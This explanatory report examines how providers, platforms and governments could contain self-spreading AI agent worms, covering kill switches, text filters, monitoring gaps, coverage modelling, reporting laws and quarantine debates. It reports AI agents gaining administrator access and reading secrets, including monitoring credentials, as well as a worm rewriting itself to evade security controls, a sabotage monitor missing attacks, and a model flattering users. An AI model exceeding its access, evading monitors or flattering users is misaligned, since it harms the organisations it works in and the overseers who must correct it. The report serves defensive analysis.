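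Either switch has to work from a place that the agent can't reach. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a program that rewrote its own code after failed attempts, in some cases to get around local security controls. The researchers put all of their containment outside the machines it ran on. A customer's agent normally has no access to the provider's servers, so the provider's switch meets this condition. The condition is harder to meet for agents that a provider runs inside its own systems. During the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of a security monitoring tool.

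### Does a provider see enough?

A large provider probably sees enough to detect an outbreak. Suppose it serves 30% of agents, its monitor flags 65% of the infected agents it serves, and it waits for four matching cases. At AgentWorm's average rates, it would have four matches after about 21 infections, which takes 2.1 cycles. It would then have another 2.1 cycles to activate a filter before the worm reaches 1% of 40,000 agents.

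Stopping the outbreak takes wider coverage than detecting it. Even if the filter works perfectly for the provider's customers, the worm still grows 3.2-fold per cycle among everyone else's agents, down from 4.15-fold without the filter. As with other protections, the filter has to cover 68% of all agents to end the outbreak, even if operators clean half of the infected ones each cycle. Several providers would probably have to apply it, unless the worm works only on one provider's models, in which case that provider could stop it alone.

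A provider also cannot see all the use of its models, because many customers reach them through a cloud company. Amazon, for example, says that the developers whose models it offers through Bedrock have no access to customers' prompts. Anthropic therefore could not look for a worm among agents that use Claude through Bedrock, and Amazon would have to do it.

A provider's monitors may miss attacks even in activity the provider can see. Anthropic tested the monitoring it uses to catch sabotage by its own models, running each of 40 simulated attacks past the monitor ten times. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. These attacks were not worms, so the rates don't carry over. But the uneven results matter for a worm because each copy gives the monitor another chance to catch it. Those extra chances help if the monitor occasionally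 catches that kind of attack, but help little if the monitor consistently misses such attacks.

Close monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for the company's research models in which simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Searching for one known text would use far less, but it can begin only after someone has found the worm.

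### May it look?

OpenAI keeps business customers' prompts for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse, but it doesn't store prompts from approved customers who have zero-retention contracts. Anthropic offers similar contracts and keeps the results of its safety checks.

Under a zero-retention contract, a provider can't search last week's prompts for a newly discovered worm, which is how it would find the first infected agent and the agents infected since. It may still be able to filter prompts as they pass through. The customers with the strictest contracts, such as banks and hospitals, often have the most to lose from an outbreak.

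As a compromise, the provider could store only a fingerprint of each paragraph in a startup file. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text itself. If the same new fingerprint appeared for hundreds of unrelated customers within an hour, the provider would know that something was spreading without having kept anyone's files. But fingerprints would miss paraphrases, because they match only identical text. Customers would also have to agree, since some contracts may rule out storing even fingerprints.

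### Victims, attackers and weak evidence

Providers usually respond to abuse by banning the account behind it. In an agent worm outbreak, almost every account that sends the worm's text belongs to a victim. A ban would cut off a company whose agent read a message containing the worm, while the attacker may have stopped using the service after the first infection.

Stolen keys make it even harder to tell who is responsible. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a flaw that exposed Moltbook's whole database, including 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some conversations contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys in plain text. If an attacker used one of these keys to launch a worm, OpenAI's records would link the worm to the key's owner.

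Blocking a worm's text is faster than blocking its senders, and fairer to victims. But filters can also block defenders, as Hugging Face found when providers' safety filters blocked its investigation. A provider that blocks a worm's text therefore needs a list of security teams that may still send it.

How much evidence a provider needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let q be the probability that the outbreak is real, H the harm that a block prevents if it is, and F the harm that the block does if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile if qH > (1 − q)F, which means

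q > F/(F + H).

Suppose a real outbreak would take 1,000 hours to clean up if the provider waited. If honest users would lose 50 hours to a mistaken text filter, the provider should apply the filter once it is 5% sure the outbreak is real. If they would lose 10,000 hours to a mistaken withdrawal of a model, it should be 91% sure before withdrawing it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a provider with only broad measures will tend to wait, and why it should prepare narrow ones.

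According to O'Brien and colleagues, a provider may hesitate to order a shutdown for reasons that include lost revenue, legal risk, damage to its reputation and competitors that keep selling. Staff may also misjudge an alert, as OpenAI staff did in June 2026 when they let a test continue.

OpenAI has since changed the default for its own research models. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The pause could therefore take up to an hour from detection. For a worm with an hourly cycle, the limit for applying a shared filter is 1.9 to 4.2 hours, so an hour is fast enough. With OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat, the limit is 57 minutes to 2.1 hours, so an hour might be too long. OpenAI says its end goal is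 for software to shut down severe cases without waiting for people.

### How long real shutdowns took

No provider is known to have stopped an agent worm outside a laboratory, so the evidence comes from other kinds of shutdown.

| Case | Action | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Moltbook, January 2026 | Closing a hole in its database | 83 minutes from report to first fix, 2 hours 54 minutes to the last |
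| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Replacing a model with its previous version | About 24 hours |
| Moltbook, early 2026 | From the breach to the site's restart | About three days |
| OpenAI's research models, July 2026 | Shutting down a model family after an alert | Four days, and ten until the last known copy stopped |
| Claude, September 2025 | Investigating a spying campaign and banning its accounts | Ten days |

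Moltbook responded quickly because outsiders told it exactly what was wrong. Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January and helped with the repair. Shortly after midnight, Wiz found that anyone could still edit any post, which would have let an attacker expose thousands of agents to a worm. Moltbook fixed that problem 13 minutes later.

VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* reports that Moltbook went offline during the repair and reset every agent's key. The reset locked out anyone with a stolen key, but it would not have removed a worm from an agent's startup file. The site restarted on 3 February, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026).

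OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update is a better guide to how fast a provider can change a model that hundreds of millions of people use. The update had made the model flatter its users. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on a Sunday night to limit the problem, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. The company said the rollback took about 24 hours to complete without destabilising the service. Changing the system prompt or a filter may therefore be the only measure that reaches everyone within an hour or two.

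Account bans took longer because Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together. In the 2025 campaign, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and Anthropic banned the group's accounts over ten days as it identified them. Attackers can also replace banned accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese AI companies had used to copy Claude's abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

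Marketplaces for add-on packages, or skills, can remove a package that carries a worm instead of cutting off the package's users. In early February 2026 the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious packages among 2,857 on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. ClawHub then began automatically hiding any package reported by more than three users. This can hide a malicious package within minutes, but four false accounts could also get a harmless package hidden. Hiding a package also doesn't remove the copies that agents have already installed.

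Providers have also cut off their own models' access to tools. In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. OpenAI took a similar step after the July incident, pausing its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, but a significant number of tasks involving its Astra model were still paused in mid-August. Restarting safely took much longer than stopping, and a provider that expects a long recovery has another reason to hesitate before shutting models down.

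A provider can also treat outside agents as a group. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run outside agent programs such as OpenClaw at a flat rate and told them to pay by use instead, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). To enforce such a rule, a provider has to recognise which requests come from those programs. It could use the same ability to slow or pause the programs' requests during an outbreak while people continued to chat with the model.

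### Models that no provider runs

All of these measures fail if no provider controls the agent's access to its model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download and run, and they can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

The clearest demonstration is the worm that researchers at the University of Toronto and partner institutions presented in June 2026. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) quotes David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, calling it a "wake-up call". The worm relied on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single high-end graphics processor. It is designed to run the model on suitable machines it takes over and let the other infected machines share it.

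The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time. On average, it found a weakness in 31.3 machines, gained full control of 23.1 (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%), or about one new machine every eight hours. The worm spread at a roughly constant rate at first, then slowed as only difficult machines remained.

Most individual attacks failed. In *Import AI 467*, Clark multiplies the success rates of the three stages of an attack to estimate that about 37% of full attacks succeed. A direct count gives 32% (306 of 954 attempts). The worm still spread because its copies kept attacking the same machines until an attempt succeeded.

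The test conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, and none ran software that detects or blocks attacks. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of processors provided by the researchers, so those runs did not test whether the worm could install the model on a captured machine. In a separate test, the worm managed this in 69% of 32 attempts. The results show that a worm can sustain itself without a provider, but not how far it would spread in a well-defended company.

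The Toronto worm infects computers rather than AI agents. It breaks in through software flaws, weak passwords and careless settings, and it brings its own model, whereas an agent worm usually depends on whatever model its victims' owners have chosen. Because the victim doesn't need to have an AI agent, a warning in a startup file would do nothing. The relevant defences are updates, separate networks and strict access rules.

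Hosting companies can often act against agent worms even when the agents use open-weight models. At least four of the five models in the AgentWorm trials have open weights, including Kimi-K2.5 and Minimax-M2.5. These models are too large for most personal computers, so many agent owners rent access from a hosting company, which can filter text or revoke keys just as OpenAI can. However, several companies may host the same model, and an owner can switch between them in minutes. Hosting companies also cannot filter or cut off small models that run on owners' own machines, and those models are likely to be among the easiest to infect.

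In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building the switch into hardware, using AI chips that stop working without a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all of them, and it would not affect chips already in use.

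### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest power in force. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also commits companies to take such steps if a model's risks become unacceptable. Neither the Commission's power nor the code sets a deadline in minutes or hours. It is unclear whether the rules cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

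California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they respond to critical safety incidents and to report any that occur, normally within 15 days. It doesn't require a kill switch. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model fully, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would go further. It would require large providers to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access, and suspend a particular account or pattern of use. The homeland security secretary could order these steps after a serious incident, and a company that disobeyed could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in early September.

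Its definition of an incident would probably include an agent worm, because it covers a model that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its operating rules without permission. A worm that rewrites a startup file does much the same. But the secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determine that an incident had occurred, which is unlikely to happen within a few hours. The duty to have a switch ready would therefore help more against a fast worm than the power to order its use.

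The bill would apply only to companies that offer a model as a service and, with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a developer that only publishes open weights would be exempt. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted calls for the bill, began in a test, so lawyers could dispute whether the bill would have covered it.

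### Concentrated power and dependent services

A switch that stops a worm in thousands of organisations can also stop their legitimate work. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that a few private companies already hold most of the power over AI, and that the government would still depend on their cooperation under the bill it describes. A provider could misuse a prepared filter to hinder a competitor's agents or suppress a text it dislikes, and customers might see only an unexplained refusal.

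Government control brings its own risk. Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, and the secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force until then, so a mistaken one could keep a model offline for a week before the secretary had to answer. Publishing a record of each use of shutdown powers and making shutdowns expire automatically would limit the damage from both kinds of misuse. Outsiders can't easily check such decisions today. The EU's AI Office doesn't publish whether the Commission has used its powers, and OpenAI declined to give two members of Congress the logs of the July incident.

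Even a justified shutdown can be dangerous when customers depend on the model. The bill would have regulators consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and it lists switching to a backup system or an earlier model as possible measures. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers agree on such fallbacks with customers before an emergency, and that contracts allow providers to restrict access. Switching models doesn't remove a worm stored in an agent's files. If a hospital's booking agent switches to another provider but loads the same infected startup file, the worm moves with it, so the backup agent also needs its own clean files.

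## Containment across organisations and platforms

A model provider can block a worm only among its own customers. The worm can still spread through agents that use another company's model, so containing it usually takes several organisations. Their combined effect depends on their coverage, which is the share of paths between agents that have a containment measure in force. A path is any route by which text from one agent can reach another, such as a shared channel.

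### Why coverage can matter more than speed

A filter that starts late gives the worm extra time to grow but then stops it. A filter with gaps may never stop it. In the AgentWorm projection, with its average of 3.15 new infections per infected agent per cycle, a filter that covers an evenly spread share c of paths slows the worm as much as making that share of agents immune. The outbreak shrinks only if operators also clean a large enough share g of infected agents per cycle:

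(1 + 3.15(1 − c))(1 − g) < 1.

| Coverage | Doubling time without cleaning | Cleaning per cycle needed to end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 cycles | 76% |
| 75% | 1.2 cycles | 44% |
| 90% | 2.5 cycles | 24% |
| 99% | 22 cycles | 3% |

Suppose one filter starts at the first infection but covers only 75% of paths, and another covers every path but starts four cycles later. The later filter stops the worm at about 300 agents. With the earlier one, the worm passes 300 agents within ten cycles and keeps spreading.

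### Code Red with filters on part of the internet

Moore and colleagues assumed a filter on every path when they worked out reaction times for Code Red, but they also simulated filters on only some paths. They used internet routing data from the day of the outbreak to match 338,652 of the infected machines to the 6,378 networks they belonged to. In one set of runs, customer networks filtered all traffic entering or leaving them. In the other, the largest internet providers filtered all the traffic they carried, including traffic passing between other networks. Every filter had a reaction time of two hours, which had kept the worm below 1% when every path was filtered.

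| Who filters | Share of paths between vulnerable machines covered | Machines infected after 24 hours (95% certainty) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | 74.6% | Over 25% |
| 20 largest providers | 95.0% | A minority |
| 40 largest providers | 98.2% | Under 5% |

The networks without filters held roughly a quarter of the vulnerable machines, so the worm seems to have infected nearly all the vulnerable machines on those networks. The filters protected the networks that had them but did little to protect the others.

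The position of the filters mattered far more than their number. When half of the customer networks took part, more than 5,000 networks filtered Code Red, but it still infected more than 10% of machines. The ten largest providers covered 88% of the paths between machines, because other networks' traffic passed through them.

Filters at the 100 largest providers could not contain a worm ten times faster than Code Red, although they covered 99.7% of the paths between networks and 98.9% of those between individual machines. The worm infected at least 18% of machines, however quickly the filters started. The filters could hold infections to 1% only if the worm sent at most 30 probes per second.

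If the uncovered 1.1% of paths were scattered evenly, one infected machine would lead to about 1,800 infected machines in a day on average, or 0.5% of the total. The simulated worm probably infected many more because the gaps are clustered. Machines inside one network can reach each other without crossing a filter at its border, so a worm that gets in can infect most of them. A company whose agents talk to each other on an internal channel has the same kind of gap.

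### What takes the place of the large carriers

Model providers, messaging platforms, skill marketplaces and the makers of agent programs all sit on many paths between agents, but none carries other people's traffic quite the way an internet provider does.

Model providers are the most concentrated. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces. If all three filtered a worm perfectly and agents mixed at random, each infected agent using another provider's model would infect an average of 0.38 more such agents per cycle. The outbreak would double about every two cycles but stay mostly within the remaining 12% of agents.

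That estimate is a year old and probably overstates the share of agents that use the three companies' models. It describes business customers, but many owners of hobby agents use cheaper open-weight models. Some of the 88% may also pass through cloud companies, which would have to run the filter themselves.

A messaging platform can block a worm whichever models its members' agents use, if it can read the messages. Signal and other services with end-to-end encryption cannot read them. Email has no single operator, although a few large companies handle much of it. A marketplace such as ClawHub can act only on the packages it distributes, but packages were the most successful route in the AgentWorm trials. The maker of an agent program could send every installation a safer default setting, but this would protect only the owners who install the update.

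These organisations can cover each other's gaps. If the participating model providers served 60% of agents and the participating platforms carried 60% of messages, only 16% of the worm's attempts would escape both, assuming the two were independent. In practice more would escape, because agents missed by one group would tend to be missed by the other. An owner who runs a local model may well run a private chat server too, and neither filter would reach that agent.

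The analogy with carriers also fails because agents reword what they pass on, and because they can change routes, as OpenAI's agents did during the break-in at Hugging Face.

### A worm that crossed between agent programs

The Code Red worm infected only machines that ran one Microsoft web server program, but an agent worm is written in ordinary language, which agents built on different software can all read. Zha and Wang tested whether such a worm could cross from one agent program to another without adaptation.

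In the test, an infected agent posted the worm in a messaging channel it shared with an agent running on a different program. The second agent saved the text in its own files and completed the infection cycle. The chain infected three agents, and nobody intervened after the first message. As with the researchers' other tests, this shows only that crossing between programs is possible.

In a separate test, an infected agent with few permissions passed the worm to another that could run commands and access the internet, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions. A supplier's limited agent could therefore give an attacker a way into a customer's more powerful agent if the two share a channel. The maker of either agent could protect only its own side, but the channel's operator could block the message for both.

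### Reporting deadlines against outbreak times

California's SB 53 already requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will from 1 January 2027. Their reporting deadlines appear below, next to the time the worm takes to reach 1% of 40,000 agents in the AgentWorm projection.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Worm reaches 1% of agents, one-minute cycle | 1.9 to 4.2 minutes |
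| Worm reaches 1% of agents, hourly cycle | 1.9 to 4.2 hours |
| Worm reaches 1% of agents, daily cycle | 1.9 to 4.2 days |
| Report due in either state, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| Report due in New York, other critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| Report due in California, other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

The legal reporting periods also start late. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days run from discovery, according to the copy of the law published by Counsel Stack. In 2026, discovery alone often took days or weeks. A 72-hour report has little chance of arriving before an outbreak is large unless the worm's cycle lasts a day or more.

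Many worms would never trigger New York's duty to report. The act counts four things as a critical safety incident:

- access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

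A worm that deleted files at hundreds of companies could fall short of all four.

The reporting duty also does not cover most of the organisations that could block a worm. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the duty applies to companies that train the largest models and exempts those that only use, host or build on other companies' models. A messaging platform or skill marketplace that discovered an outbreak would not have to report it under this law.

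The reports also do not go to other defenders. New York's reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, which may pass them to other government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Each report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Another company could not build a filter from these details, because the report need not include the worm's text, links or package names.

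Reporting is also meant to ensure that authorities track severe events and address them promptly, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. An official who receives similar reports from two developers can recognise a common cause that neither company could see. A deadline also limits how long a company can keep an incident to itself, which matters after delays such as the one over the Medicare breach. An outbreak can continue long after its peak, as Code Red did, so a report on the third day could still help with the clean-up.

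### How warnings travel

Defenders need a much faster channel to warn each other. A company that runs 400 of the 40,000 agents would recognise an outbreak too late for a shared filter if it relied only on its own alerts. Ten such companies pooling their alerts would recognise it with 1.3 cycles to spare. If each cycle lasts an hour, they would have 78 minutes to exchange the alerts, agree on a filter and switch it on, so a warning left in an inbox overnight would be too late.

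In conventional cybersecurity, companies in the same industry already exchange warnings through membership groups called information sharing and analysis centres. Banks have had one since 1999. In 2016 the US government opened Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets members' computers exchange details such as malicious internet addresses without waiting for a person. A similar message could carry an agent worm's links or package names. But automation doesn't guarantee participation. The homeland security department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

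Standards for digital identity offer a second route. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, completed in 2025, lets one service send another an automatic warning to stop trusting a login or session. Companies could use it to suspend an infected agent's access in many places at once. They would have to connect their systems beforehand, and the agent would need its own identity, because revoking a login it shares with its owner would lock out the owner too.

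The US government was still working out its arrangements for AI in late 2026. In July, it announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Such information helps companies prepare, but it does not alert them to a worm that is already spreading.

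CISA, the government's main cybersecurity agency, is not on the White House's AI task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who warned that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report proposing instead that CISA be the lead agency for protecting models and data centres. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026), published in May, covers the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, an industry group that wants to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. The group's plans are not specific to AI agents.

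### Whether to act on another company's warning

A company that acts on a single warning can react quickly, but anyone who can send a false warning can disrupt it. Waiting for a second warning reduces that risk but gives a worm more time to spread. In *Automatically Deducing Propagation Sequences that Circumvent a Collaborative Worm Defense*, Briesemeister and Porras modelled local networks that alerted each other. They found that acting on a single report always saved some networks, while waiting for corroboration usually did not guarantee that any would be saved.

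One compromise is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A single alert from a known member could trigger a half-hour hold on messages containing a particular link, and the hold would lapse unless other members reported the same link. A false alert would then delay some messages without cutting anyone off.

Digital signatures stop outsiders from forging alerts, but they don't show that an alert is true. A member may be mistaken, or an attacker may have broken into its systems. Alerts should therefore include a sample that the recipient can check. This creates a danger that older warning systems did not have, because a sample of an agent worm is text that can infect an agent. Some companies, including Hugging Face, use language models to sort their security alerts. The sample should go to an ordinary matching program or an isolated test agent, and never to an agent that can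 write to others.

Companies also have commercial reasons to hesitate before issuing warnings or blocking agents. A provider that warns of a worm among its customers draws attention to its own weakness, and one that warns of infected agents on a rival's service may look self-serving. If several large providers jointly refuse a smaller company's agents, that company could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

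The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 eases part of this problem by protecting companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share warnings, but it does not let them disable other people's systems. The act was close to expiring in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). On 12 November the AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Fewer of them may want to report attacks if they lose the act's legal protection.

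### Who may disconnect someone else's agents

A company can generally refuse messages from outside agents, and a platform or provider can suspend customers under its contract with them. Neither has a general right to enter another company's computers and clean its agents. Containment across organisations therefore depends mostly on many companies cutting off their own connections after the same warning. People have long disagreed about whether anyone should have wider authority.

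In October 2010 Scott Charney, a vice president at Microsoft, proposed treating infected home computers as a public health problem. Internet providers and others would check a computer's health before giving it full access, and could quarantine it to protect everyone else. Charney preferred voluntary action, with governments stepping in if that failed, and wanted the checks to show a computer's condition without revealing its contents or owner. KrebsOnSecurity (2010) reported that the US communications regulator was also considering ways to encourage internet providers to clean up infected computers.

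Schneier on Security's *Internet Quarantines*, published that November, calls the idea worth considering but sets four conditions for a quarantine to work. Defenders must be able to recognise an infection, the separation must hold, only a small part of the population must need isolating, and the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks. Agent worms make the first two conditions hard to meet, because infected agents may do no visible harm and can switch channels. The third means defenders must act early, because quarantine stops being practical once most agents carry the worm.

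The essay's larger objection is political. The internet has no owner to decide whom to disconnect, as a company network does, so somebody would have to set the standard for infection, hear appeals and check for abuse. The power to disconnect people could also be used against those who share pirated films or run unlicensed software. SC Media's *Low-hanging fruit in walled gardens* accepts that a provider may suspend an infected computer but doubts that any organisation can accurately judge which ones to suspend. A large provider that judged its competitors' AI agents would raise both concerns.

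Charney withdrew the central part of the plan within months. In a speech quoted in *Microsoft Tells Broadband ISPs NOT to Ban Malware Infected PCs* (MarkJ, 2011), he named three flaws: people might not want a provider to scan their machines, the work would burden providers, and a quarantined customer with internet telephony might be unable to call an ambulance. Under the revised plan, which Dark Reading's *RSA* also reported, computers would present a health certificate to services such as banks, without involving internet providers. Each service could then decide how much access to give.

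MarkJ pointed out that malware could make an infected computer look healthy. An infected agent that vouched for itself could do the same. An agent's certificate would therefore have to come from software that the agent can't change, such as a program that compares the agent's startup files with an approved copy.

Later studies suggest that the narrower form of quarantine works, in which a provider isolates its own customers and tells them how to fix the problem. *Tell me you fixed it* followed 1,688 customers of a medium-sized internet provider whose equipment attackers could misuse. Of those in quarantine, 87% fixed the fault, even though they could release themselves at any time. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* studied 220 customers whose devices had caught Mirai, a worm that infects cameras, routers and similar equipment. Quarantine with instructions removed 92% of infections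 within 14 days, although 58% to 74% of infections in the groups without a warning also disappeared. An email alone had no observable effect compared with sending nothing.

Cleaning 92% of infections in 14 days means removing about 16% of the remaining infections each day, if the pace is steady. At that pace, an outbreak of a worm with AgentWorm's average success rate and a daily cycle would end if filters covered 94% of paths. With an hourly cycle, the same clean-up removes less than 1% of infections per cycle, and filters would have to cover 99.8% of paths. They may need to cover even more, because restarting a device removes Mirai from its memory, but a worm in a startup file survives a restart.
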